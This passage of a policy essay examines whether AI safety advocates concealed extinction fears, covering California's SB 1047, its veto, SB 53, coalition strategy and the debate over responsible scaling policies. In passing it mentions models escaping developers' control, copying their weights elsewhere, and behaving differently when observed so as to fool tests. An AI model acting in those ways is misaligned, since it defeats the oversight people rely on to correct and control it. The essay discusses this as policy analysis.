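State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 is a good test of the Trojan horse charge because anyone can read its text and both sides spent months arguing about its purpose. Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses of the California legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

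### What the bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), mainly applied to companies that developed "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) counted as a developer only if it spent more than $10 million on the computing.

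The purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
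- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The drafters did not specify how many people "mass casualties" meant or set an upper limit on any of these harms. An AI system that escaped its makers' control and killed everyone would be acting with little oversight and committing mass murder, so the bill covered extinction without mentioning it. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature instead named weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

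A developer's duties ran roughly in this order:

1. Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and tampering and be able to shut it down. It also had to write a safety protocol with tests for critical harm, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.
2. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and add safeguards.
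3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Nor could it use the model itself, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.
4. From 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, signed by a senior executive.
5. It had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it.

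Under the bill, safety incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the "escape" of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), if either increased the risk of critical harm. Readers of the definitions could therefore see that the drafters worried about losing control of an AI system, but not how severe they thought the consequences might be.

Under the shutdown requirement, which many people called a "kill switch", a developer had to be able to stop the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer had to describe in its safety protocol when it would do this. Companies that ran very large computing clusters had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to shut down that customer's work.

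If a developer's violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million.

### How the bill lost its ban on training

The bill had been stricter in the spring. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covers the version of 20 March.

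| Subject | March 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance; no minimum cost | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million |
| Before training | Developer to certify, under penalty of perjury, whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities; if it couldn't, safeguards, and no training while an unreasonable risk remained | Safety protocol and shutdown capability; no ban on training |
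| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency, overseen by a new nine-member board |
| Civil penalties for unsafe practices | Available for any violation | Available only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Deletion or full shutdown of the model among the listed remedies | Ordinary injunctions |

Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the last big round of changes. Calvin was a policy lawyer at the Action Fund, which the Center for AI Safety had set up to do its lobbying. The amendments weakened the safety standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases. Other changes made the bill tougher by requiring developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports and by imposing binding rules on auditors. Opponents complained that the Frontier Model Division had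 been abolished in name only. Calvin's overview partly supports this complaint, because the division's three most important duties passed to an existing agency.

Wiener told KQED, in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom. He also wanted to satisfy Anthropic, which had said in July that it could not support the bill as it stood. KQED reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe. This slightly overstates the change, since the final text still allowed him to seek an injunction, or penalties over an imminent threat.

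The ban on training is the best evidence in the bill's text for the accelerationists' suspicion, because it could have stopped a project before the model existed. But the ban was in a published bill, and Wiener gave it up. A group planning to use the bill to halt AI research would have lost its most useful clause, though the group may have had no choice.

### What the sponsors and Wiener told people

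In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by helping to develop and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth movement Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. The Center was already known for its 2023 statement on extinction. Six weeks before the final votes, Fortune (2024) reminded readers that Open Philanthropy funded the Center and that effective altruists focus on AI's existential risk to humanity.

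Calvin told KQED that people did not have to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible to support the bill. He said AI could also cause more banal catastrophes by helping hackers take down infrastructure or helping somebody build a bioweapon. This partly disclosed the fear of extinction, because a listener could infer that some supporters did find the "kills-everyone" scenarios plausible. But his wording made extinction sound like a film plot, even though his organisation's sister charity had asked the world to treat the risk as seriously as nuclear war.

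*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office about the 49–15 vote, lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and "automated crime", but leaves out extinction. "Automated crime" comes closer to a euphemism than anything else in Wiener's campaign. It presumably stands for the bill's clause about models that act with little oversight, but most readers would picture a program that empties bank accounts, not one that kills people because nobody can stop it.

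Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, criticised the bill for addressing "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. In his reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) complained that opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers". Whatever one thought of "Terminator" risks, he wrote, they "are not the focus of this legislation". He pointed to engineered pathogens and attacks on the power grid, and listed nine other California bills about deepfakes, discrimination and similar problems.

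This was a fair description of the bill's emphasis. But Wiener did not mention the clause that covered an AI takeover, and Lofgren would have been misled if she had concluded that the bill did not cover one. It is less clear what Wiener himself believed. One supporter has recounted that a friend explained AI risk to Wiener in his office and later heard that he had taken it to heart. So Wiener had probably heard the argument about extinction, but he may not have accepted it.

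Lofgren's complaint also shows that she knew the bill was about more than hackers, and that she counted its connection with existential risk against it. She had no vote in Sacramento, though, and there is no comparable record of what the state legislators who did vote understood about the sponsors.

### The charge that the bill was meant to stop AI

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made the accusation in the Pirate Wires article in which he called the Center the bill's drafter "in all but name". He wrote that "doomers" had set up groups with "nonpartisan and official-sounding names", and that legislators who knew no better listened to them because nobody else had turned up. He also reported that the Center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had set up its lobbying arm after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for help.

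Ball's best evidence for a larger aim is that the Center, one of the bill's sponsors, had proposed strict rules in 2024 for models trained with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the number in SB 1047. The Center evidently wanted to regulate far more of the industry than the bill did, but SB 1047 would not have been a very good way to do that. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation. To reach smaller developers, the Center would have had to return to the legislature and argue publicly for a lower minimum.

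Some of Ball's other evidence is weaker. Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to a housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, but that is little evidence of why he wanted to regulate AI. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold services to companies complying with the bill. After Pirate Wires reported on it, he announced that he would divest. The stake was a conflict of interest, but it suggests a profit motive rather than a fear of extinction.

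Ball's worry about open-source AI doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models would not cause critical harm, and it is hard to promise much about copies that strangers have downloaded. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's firm, kept to arguments of this kind in its formal letter to Wiener. The firm was "confident" that he meant to protect Californians, but said that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Andrew Ng likewise told KQED that the risks were "hypothetical" and that start-ups would pay for lawyers and auditors instead of engineers.

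Supporters were more misleading about how much the bill would do. After the state Senate's 29–9 vote, Senator Scott Wiener called it a "light touch, commonsense measure" in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. He told KQED that it would "simply" make laboratories do the safety tests they had promised. Ball (2024) objected in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that it would have created an auditing industry with its own regulator and made data centres check their customers' identities, a requirement that hardly anyone had debated. He was right that the bill was more than a testing rule. Wiener could reply that he had left out licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023.

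Ball also noticed that some of the bill's supporters dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. They were among the more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA whom Encode Justice had recruited, and he thought they simply disliked AI.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, calling it "well-intentioned". His main objection was that it singled out models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it held large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks.

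Newsom did not object to the sponsors' beliefs or mention extinction, effective altruism or a hidden purpose. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence, and praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". That standard would have been harder to meet for a bill that openly warned of human extinction.

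Senator Scott Wiener replied in a release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that by Newsom's account the bill both went too far and didn't go far enough. He added that the governor's office had raised none of this while there was time to amend the text. The sponsors' statements in the release are about catastrophe. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, for example, warned of biological weapons and of attacks on the financial system and the power grid. Nobody quoted there mentions extinction, although the release cites the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the extinction statement.

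Other supporters did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto and blamed lobbying by his wealthy donors. If they were right, how the bill's backers described the danger probably made little difference.

### Nate Soares and the drafter

In 2025 Nate Soares of MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, made a general plea for plain speaking in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He wrote that he was friends with some of the people who had helped to draft SB 1047, and that he had advised them to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and the need for regulations "with teeth" to avert it.

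One of these friends, whom Soares does not name, thought that events had proved the advice "dead wrong". The bill had been slightly too controversial, and a more watered-down version might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People who expect AI to kill everyone would naturally ask for drastic measures.
2. SB 1047 asked for annual safety reports.
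3. The gap between the fear and the request seems "fishy", and people can often tell.
4. Politicians therefore look for another motive, and conclude that the bill is about regulatory capture of an ordinary industry.
5. Naming the real threat, and asking for measures to match it, would have removed the suspicion.

The second step doesn't match the bill's text. Besides an annual statement, the bill required outside audits, 72-hour incident reports and a shutdown capability, and it banned the release of dangerous models. The first drafts were probably tougher than Soares suggests when he says they had "the faintest of teeth", if they resembled the March version with its ban on training. He also says the legislature "defanged" the bill, but Wiener made the August amendments himself. Soares is right that the bill was modest by the standards of someone who expects extinction. Developers would have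 written their own safety protocols, and no official would have had to approve a model before its release.

As evidence for the fourth step, Soares quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both were talking about AI regulation in general, and neither had a vote on SB 1047. Lofgren wrote about the bill itself and complained that it was too concerned with existential risk. Ball suspected a hidden motive because he thought the bill was too strict, not because it was too mild. So the best-documented critics didn't react as Soares's theory predicts, though others may have.

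A commenter on the post doubted that a more restrictive bill would have won anybody over, arguing that it would have been easier to attack and that the AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 were unlikely to have preferred a harsher one. Soares answered that he had wanted a bill designed around the extinction threat from the start, not the same bill with a few more restrictions and some talk of extinction. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would benefit the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory.

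Soares and his friend therefore disagreed less about the votes than about what the bill was for. The friend's caution made sense if the aim was to get safety testing into law in 2024, but even a defeat could have been useful if the aim was to make politicians take extinction seriously. Soares concedes that the episode didn't settle the matter, since each of them thought it supported their existing view. The friend, who later told Soares that the praise for his forthcoming book was a slight surprise, was still unsure that more courage would have helped the bill in 2023.

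The advice matters more to the accusation of concealment than the argument about votes does. If Soares's memory is right, people who helped write SB 1047 knew they could name extinction and a friend had urged them to, so its absence from the text was not an oversight. That is evidence of a deliberate choice of emphasis, but much weaker evidence of an intention to deceive, because the remark about controversy came after the veto and Soares does not report why the drafters rejected his advice at the time.

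### The milder bill that passed

Senator Scott Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it that autumn. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Wiener's office, the bill requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Soares's description of SB 1047 fits SB 53 much better than it fits SB 1047.

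In SB 53, Wiener again defined the danger by the amount of harm. The bill doubled SB 1047's damage threshold to $1 billion and replaced the undefined term "mass casualties" with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

The success of SB 53 lends some support to the drafter's view that a weaker bill could pass. But besides being weaker, SB 53 followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom himself had convened after the veto, which made it much harder for him to object that nobody had consulted the science. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discussed the lessons Wiener drew from the first fight. Neither fight shows how Soares's bill would have done, because Wiener never introduced it.

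## The defence: shared vocabulary as coalition-building

Nate Soares's friend defended the caution of SB 1047 on tactical grounds, but other people defend mainstream vocabulary on principle. They think a bill's supporters have to agree on what it should do, but can want it for different reasons.

### One rule, several reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, give a detailed academic version of this argument. They fear that if researchers worried about the present harms of AI quarrel in public with researchers worried about far more advanced systems, officials will treat both as mere interest groups. They propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for a deal between people who agree on what to do but not on why. Such a deal makes sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon and a practical problem can't wait. They say that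 such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

One of their examples for AI is a limit on tools that let a government or company manipulate what people believe. Somebody worried about surveillance wants that limit now, while a longtermist may want it because a future regime could use the tools to keep its values in force for ever. They could work on the same law without either converting the other.

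Stix and Maas also cite a public row in 2003 between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, which they say reduced the field to a caricature and wasted a chance to involve politicians. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, cultivated American officials and Soviet scientists, and helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases illustrate the argument but are too few to show that united groups usually win. They also support cooperation more than reticence. Stix and Maas also count the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set shared standards for genetic engineering, as a success, and they link its influence to the participants' commitment to "forthright" public discussion.

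Political philosophers have a similar debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* contrasts consensus theorists, who think citizens must justify laws to each other with shared reasons, with convergence theorists, who accept a law if each point of view has its own good reasons for it. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends the second position. On that view, a nurse who fears an attack on her hospital's computers and an engineer who fears extinction could both properly support a law on AI testing. But the theory is about what justifies a law, and it doesn't address whether supporters may keep their reasons to themselves.

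### Rules that serve both fears

A coalition of this kind needs rules that help with both misuse and loss of control. The usual proposals do, though not perfectly.

| Rule | Against misuse | Against loss of control | A possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Shows whether a model helps people build weapons | Shows whether a model resists instructions or deceives its testers | A tester looking for dangerous knowledge may not check for deception |
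| Incident reporting | Alerts officials to crimes committed with a model | Alerts officials to a model that acted without permission | A form about criminals may leave out incidents that involve none |
| Security | Stops thieves from copying a model | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Defences against outsiders may not stop a system already inside the network |

The gap in testing is the most serious. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* mentions programs that avoided a penalty by behaving differently when observed. Legislators who thought only about terrorists could easily write a testing rule that missed this behaviour.

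An advocate who fears loss of control therefore has a good reason to get that risk written into a bill, as it was in SB 1047, even if she leaves it out of her speeches. Opponents can then find it in the text and object, which makes leaving it out of the speeches less misleading.

### Doubts about extinction

Many advocates think extinction is possible but unlikely, so predicting it would mislead people. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the existential risk from AI is close to Toby Ord's figure of 10% over the next century. Someone who believes that can accurately say that AI "could cause a catastrophe".

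People may also doubt the remedy. One advocate, arguing from the view that the risk is about 25%, felt they could not honestly say that AI development "should stop" without specifying how, because the wrong kind of stop could make things much worse. The advocate compared such a demand to Iranian leftists' calls to end the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

These doubts are a reason to speak cautiously, but they don't justify saying nothing about extinction. A surgeon who thinks an operation has a 5% chance of killing the patient tells the patient. An advocate with a similar estimate could say "I think there is about a one-in-twenty chance that this kills everyone", which is as accurate as "catastrophic risk" and gives a lawmaker much more information.

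Sometimes other people insist on the softer words. A contributor to a report written mostly in 2023 recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing "extinction", or even "AGI". The contributor thought that pushing harder would have backfired then, but no longer would by 2025.

### Arguing from someone else's concerns

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1997) describes a respectable way to use reasons that one doesn't hold, which he calls "reasoning from conjecture". For example, an atheist might suggest to a believer that God sets limits to human liberty and that the believer's own faith therefore supports religious toleration. The atheist is offering a reason that the believer could accept, without claiming to believe in God.

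In the same way, an advocate who mainly fears extinction can explain to a parents' group how a testing rule would protect children from harmful chatbots. This is honest if the parents understand that she is addressing their concern rather than stating her own. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman, who developed Rawls's idea, counts insincerity among the objections that its defenders must answer.

Rawls sets a higher standard. He says people should exercise political power only when they "sincerely believe" that the reasons they would offer for their actions are sufficient, and reasonably think that others could accept those reasons. He meant this for fundamental political questions and mainly for officials and candidates, so it doesn't strictly apply to lobbyists, but it is still a useful test for them. A lobbyist who tells a senator that the threat of bioweapons justifies a bill should believe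 that this threat is enough on its own to justify it.

The test also rules out borrowing a partner's argument that an advocate believes is false. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in November 2025, the former climate activist Minh Nguyen cites data centres' water use as an issue on which safety advocates and broader anti-AI groups have trouble agreeing. An advocate who thinks the water problem is trivial can still march with people who think it is serious, but she shouldn't make their argument about water herself.

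### When leaving out extinction changes the decision

An invented example shows when the omission matters. A legislature is considering whether to require AI developers to report serious incidents and, separately, whether to halt the development of more powerful models. One lawmaker has heard only about AI-enabled cyberattacks, which she expects to cause $1 billion of damage a year.

To include extinction, she could value each of 330 million American lives at $10 million, which is within the range that the US Department of Transportation uses for safety rules. Losing everyone in the country would then come to $3,300 trillion. She would multiply this by how much each proposal would reduce the chance of extinction in a given year.

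| Invented figures, per year | Reporting duty | Halt on development |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | $200 billion |
| Cyberattack damage prevented | $50 million (5%) | $500 million (50%) |
| Worth it for cyberattacks alone? | Yes | No |
| Reduction in the chance of extinction | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Value of that reduction | $3.3 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| Worth it with extinction included? | Yes | Yes |

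The lawmaker should support the reporting duty whether or not anyone mentions extinction to her, even though reducing the risk of extinction accounts for nearly all of the benefit on these figures and the advocate may care about little else.

The halt costs 400 times as much as the cyberattack damage it would prevent, so an advocate who defended it by talking about hackers would give the lawmaker a reason that couldn't justify voting for it. The lawmaker also needs a chance to disagree about the probability. The halt breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by about 1 in 16,500. If she thought the reduction would be only 1 in 100,000, the benefit would be $33 billion and she should vote against it.

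Leaving out extinction can matter even for a cheap rule, if the question is how strict to make it. Suppose that adding outside audits raised the cost of the reporting duty to $100 million and the cyberattack damage it prevented to $80 million. The threat of cyberattacks alone would not justify the duty with audits, so the lawmaker would need to hear about extinction before deciding whether to add them.

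It can also matter if the rule makes a later one more likely. Suppose that passing the reporting duty raised the chance of a halt by one percentage point, and that the lawmaker thought extinction was science fiction. To her, the duty would have an expected cost of about $2 billion a year, far more than its net benefit of $30 million. She would want to know whether its backers hoped it would lead to a halt. The Trojan horse charge describes this situation.

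Shulman and Thornley's pandemic proposals resemble the reporting duty in the example. The two cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect their proposals to cost. A senator can accept this without believing that a virus could kill everyone. There has been no AI disaster on the scale of COVID-19 from which to estimate a frequency, so the same calculation for an AI rule would be much less certain.

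They make a different argument for a wider programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. On conservative assumptions, they value the American lives saved at $646 billion, and about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

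This is a good reason to think an advocate can leave out longtermism, since the programme is worth its cost even if future generations don't matter. She still has to mention the deaths of billions, because the calculation depends on them. Shulman, who was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Thornley also tell longtermists not to calculate a policy's value on longtermist assumptions and then present the policy to a government as if it had passed an ordinary cost-benefit test.

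They are wary of demands as large as a halt. They say a government could pay researchers to stay away from dangerous technologies, including those that pose only very small risks, but only at extreme cost to people alive today. They think voters would not tolerate a policy built on such measures. A halt aimed at a much larger risk might pass their test, but its supporters would have to say how large they think the risk is.

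### Extinction as an opening line

Some people accept all this and still think extinction is the wrong place to start a conversation. In 2026, a technology founder new to the field told effective altruists that they were leading with the message least likely to make people act. The founder did not dispute that the risk was real, but argued that people organise against harms that are close to them and that they can do something about, such as a higher electricity bill or a chatbot that befriends their child.

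The founder compared the largest protest by PauseAI, which wants a pause in AI development, with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town. The protest drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, while the petition collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because signing a petition takes a minute and a town can block a building much more easily than a march can block superintelligence. The founder also relied on a British experiment in which extinction came last among the harms tested.

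The founder praised campaigners who discuss extinction with members of parliament, and objected only to using it to rouse the public. Under this plan, campaigners would tell lawmakers about extinction and talk to voters mostly about children and electricity bills, which is the reverse of what the accusers describe.

Another part of the plan comes closer to the Trojan horse charge. The founder hopes that laws against familiar harms will be expanded into controls on the most powerful models, and gives Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The act followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a schoolgirl who died after seeing harmful material on Instagram, and ministers and the regulator have since extended it without new legislation. An accelerationist could reasonably describe this as starting with a small rule to get a large one. Ministers extended the British law in public,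 and the founder published the plan, but in a post written for effective altruists that a parent who signs a petition about chatbots is unlikely to have read.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people) made a similar case in April 2026. It argues that safety advocates relied for years on private meetings with officials and executives, which left the public debate to industry lobbyists and populists. By then the public was plainly unhappy about AI, but extinction had ranked last among concerns in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll. The article therefore concludes that the issue may need allies to reach the political agenda at all.

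Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these issues symptoms of a disease, an unaccountable group of billionaires, and he thinks people who fear extinction are fighting it too. John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, said, "My primary concern is x-risk," but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

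An accuser could quote Sherman's remark as evidence of intent, but he told a journalist where he wants the conversation to lead, and his suggested public pitch includes the claim that experts say AI "can kill everybody". For him, talking about children or data centres is a way to reach people he hopes to tell about extinction later.

PauseAI US puts its main demand in its name. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with many different worries about AI, provided that they agree with its proposed solutions. A person who joins because she fears for her job may never think about extinction, but she can see from the start that the group wants a pause. The Trojan horse charge requires a secret second step, which is missing here. She still has to decide whether her worry about jobs justifies a pause.

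### Partners who feel used

A coalition whose members have different reasons for joining can break up when one member learns what another really wants. Someone who did not believe in the extinction risk told the technology founder that they would refuse to join a movement concerned only with extinction, but would join one about harms already visible. Such a person might understandably leave after campaigning on deepfakes for two years and then discovering that the organisers regarded deepfakes as a recruiting tool.

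Even people who know about the organisers' beliefs can feel unwelcome. A commenter on the article about normies complained that people who join safety organisations without accepting "the doom thinking" are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". This is a single anonymous comment, though at least one other reader agreed. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned in an earlier survey that outsiders find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" in the movement.

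Advocates can best answer the accusation of concealment by telling partners their main worry at the beginning. Stix and Maas did not suggest that the two groups of researchers hide their differences, and they warned that an agreement which leaves the reasons unexamined can break down without warning when a new question comes up. An advocate could tell a union, "We mostly worry about losing control of these systems, you worry about jobs, and this bill helps with both." Some unions would refuse, but those that accepted would have much less reason to feel cheated later.

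Organisers also have to worry about how a coalition looks to officials. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argued that public support for AI rules is persuasive mainly because it looks spontaneous. He thought this apparent spontaneity had helped persuade 99 senators to reject a ban on state AI laws that summer. If safety funders were found to have organised some protests, officials could dismiss genuine ones as well. According to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking safety groups' funding and discounting advice from groups backed by the major funders. Disclosing the funding wouldn't satisfy officials who dislike the funders, but it would prevent an embarrassing discovery.

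### Remedies that stay small

The more serious objection is that a coalition formed around small harms will accept small remedies. Legislators could pass a law on chatbots for children, claim to have dealt with AI, and do nothing about systems that might escape control. A reader who replied to Transformer argued that an AI acting against its overseers isn't just a more severe form of job loss. If that is right, people who solve job loss won't necessarily go on to address the risk of losing control of AI.

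Leicht thinks a popular movement would also find it hard to change its demands. Safety advocates keep revising theirs because the technology changes. He says a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have been basically unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners can move on from seat belts to speed limits when they see deaths fall. The risk of extinction has no such measure, so members would probably judge success by something else, and groups with more popular causes could take over the movement.

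McCoy replies that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape what it passes. Advocates who wait for a coalition focused on extinction risk may therefore have no influence on the law. This is a persuasive reason to join a broader coalition, but joining doesn't guarantee that the bill will address loss of control. Stix and Maas offer a partial safeguard by proposing that partners agree on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests, rather than a vague principle like "responsible AI development". Partners worried about loss of control can then check whether the tests cover it.

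Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each with its own members and issue. His model is Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice, and has also worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. He says such groups should credibly represent their members' convictions, and a coalition of that kind is honest. But he also sees an advantage in groups that people can't identify as mainly concerned with safety, because they can provide "cloud cover and political muscle". Such cover is useful because the audience doesn't see what is behind it. If a safety funder started a youth group to provide cover, its members could be completely sincere about fighting child abuse while the funder hid its reason for funding them.

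## Insider testimony: the case for saying it openly

Some of the harshest complaints about safety advocates hiding their beliefs come from people who share those beliefs. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, published a post called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers. They wanted all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stop immediately, and thought that otherwise there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would die. They wrote that many others in the movement believed this too but had not said so in public.

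### The reasoning behind the silence

Leahy and Alfour had discussed a halt with safety researchers, investors and politicians. Too many of these people claimed to follow roughly the same approach:

1. It would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that is not feasible.
2. I will therefore argue for something feasible, even if it is not ideal.
3. If I voice a belief outside the Overton window (the range of positions people can take in politics without losing standing), people will take me less seriously on the feasible proposal.
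4. So I will be tactical about what I say, though I will avoid outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour call this lying. Their definition covers hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others, regardless of what the person intended or how it felt.

These insiders heard the reasoning themselves, so they are better witnesses than a journalist who infers a lobbyist's beliefs from her funder. But they don't identify the people who gave it. They also had a motive to believe in hidden supporters, because they kept hearing that they were a minority even among safety advocates.

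Some commenters on the post had noticed the same thing. One had heard most serious safety advocates say that AI should be shut down but couldn't be, and that trying and failing might make extinction more likely, so they didn't know what to advocate. Another remembered a very senior figure in AI governance calling the March 2023 pause letter stupid because it would make later policy work harder. These recollections are anonymous or second-hand, but together they make it likely that the reasoning was common.

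The main thing these people kept quiet about was a wish to stop AI, which accelerationists had long suspected. This gives the accelerationists some support, but less than it may seem to. The Trojan horse charge is that advocates promote modest rules as a way of getting a halt later. A person who follows the four steps has given up on a halt and promotes a modest rule as a substitute.

### The quarrel over responsible scaling policies

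The post's main target was the responsible scaling policy, or RSP, a set of rules that an AI company writes for itself. "Scaling" means training larger models with more computing power. A typical policy works like this:

1. The company lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help somebody build a biological weapon.
2. It tests for them as its models grow.
3. If a model comes close to having one, the company adds stronger safeguards, for example against theft of the model.
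4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it stops scaling until they are.

Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in the fourth case, as quoted by PC Gamer, so supporters could describe an RSP as a conditional pause. Leahy and Alfour thought RSPs signalled to outsiders that there was an acceptable way to keep going. They complained that Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme position. They also complained that Paul Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had called its own version a "pragmatic middle ground", and wrote that the "loudest silence" was Christiano's.

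Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if people could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. Six months earlier, he had also published his estimates of the risk of AI takeover. The accusation that he hid his fear of catastrophe therefore fails, and the accusation that he hid a wish for a halt is weak, because he had already disclosed most of that view by saying that slower development would be safer.

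The post had invited anyone who thought that a saner world would stop AGI progress to say so publicly. One defender of RSPs did so at once, writing that he would press a magic button to stop it for 50 years. Another commenter pointed out that he had already praised pause advocacy in the first sentence of his post about RSPs. But he saw no need to make everyone declare this, and he didn't think a generic government pause would be good policy. He compared the demand to climate politics, where he thought scientists had helped by saying that warming was real, but campaigners had done harm by pushing them to endorse an end to economic growth.

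A commenter called Ryan, who was friendly with many of the groups under attack, thought Leahy and Alfour had misunderstood the people being criticised. In his view, many of them feared a catastrophe but did not believe that only a halt would bring the risk below 10%. He roughly estimated the overall risk at 35%, and thought well-designed RSPs, enforced by a regulator, could reduce it to under 5%. He also doubted that a pause in scaling alone would help much, because if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, companies could make a sudden leap when it ended. He thought a useful pause would have to cover chip factories too, and that many people avoided the slogan because the right kind of pause was hard to design and explain.

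His objection is persuasive, because "we should stop" is a much more specific belief than "this might kill us". But Ryan agreed with part of the post. He wanted people and companies to state their views on the risk clearly, and called it "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to stay respectable and gain power.

One of Christiano's colleagues objected to the accusation of bad faith itself, arguing that if people treat someone's words as part of a hidden plan, they can't take anything he says at face value, and discussion becomes basically impossible. The colleague wanted really strong evidence before anyone made such an accusation, and found very little in the post. This is a good rule for people who have to work together, but it also protects anyone who is acting in bad faith, since the proof is usually in private conversations that the other side can't repeat.

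### A campaign that did not give its name
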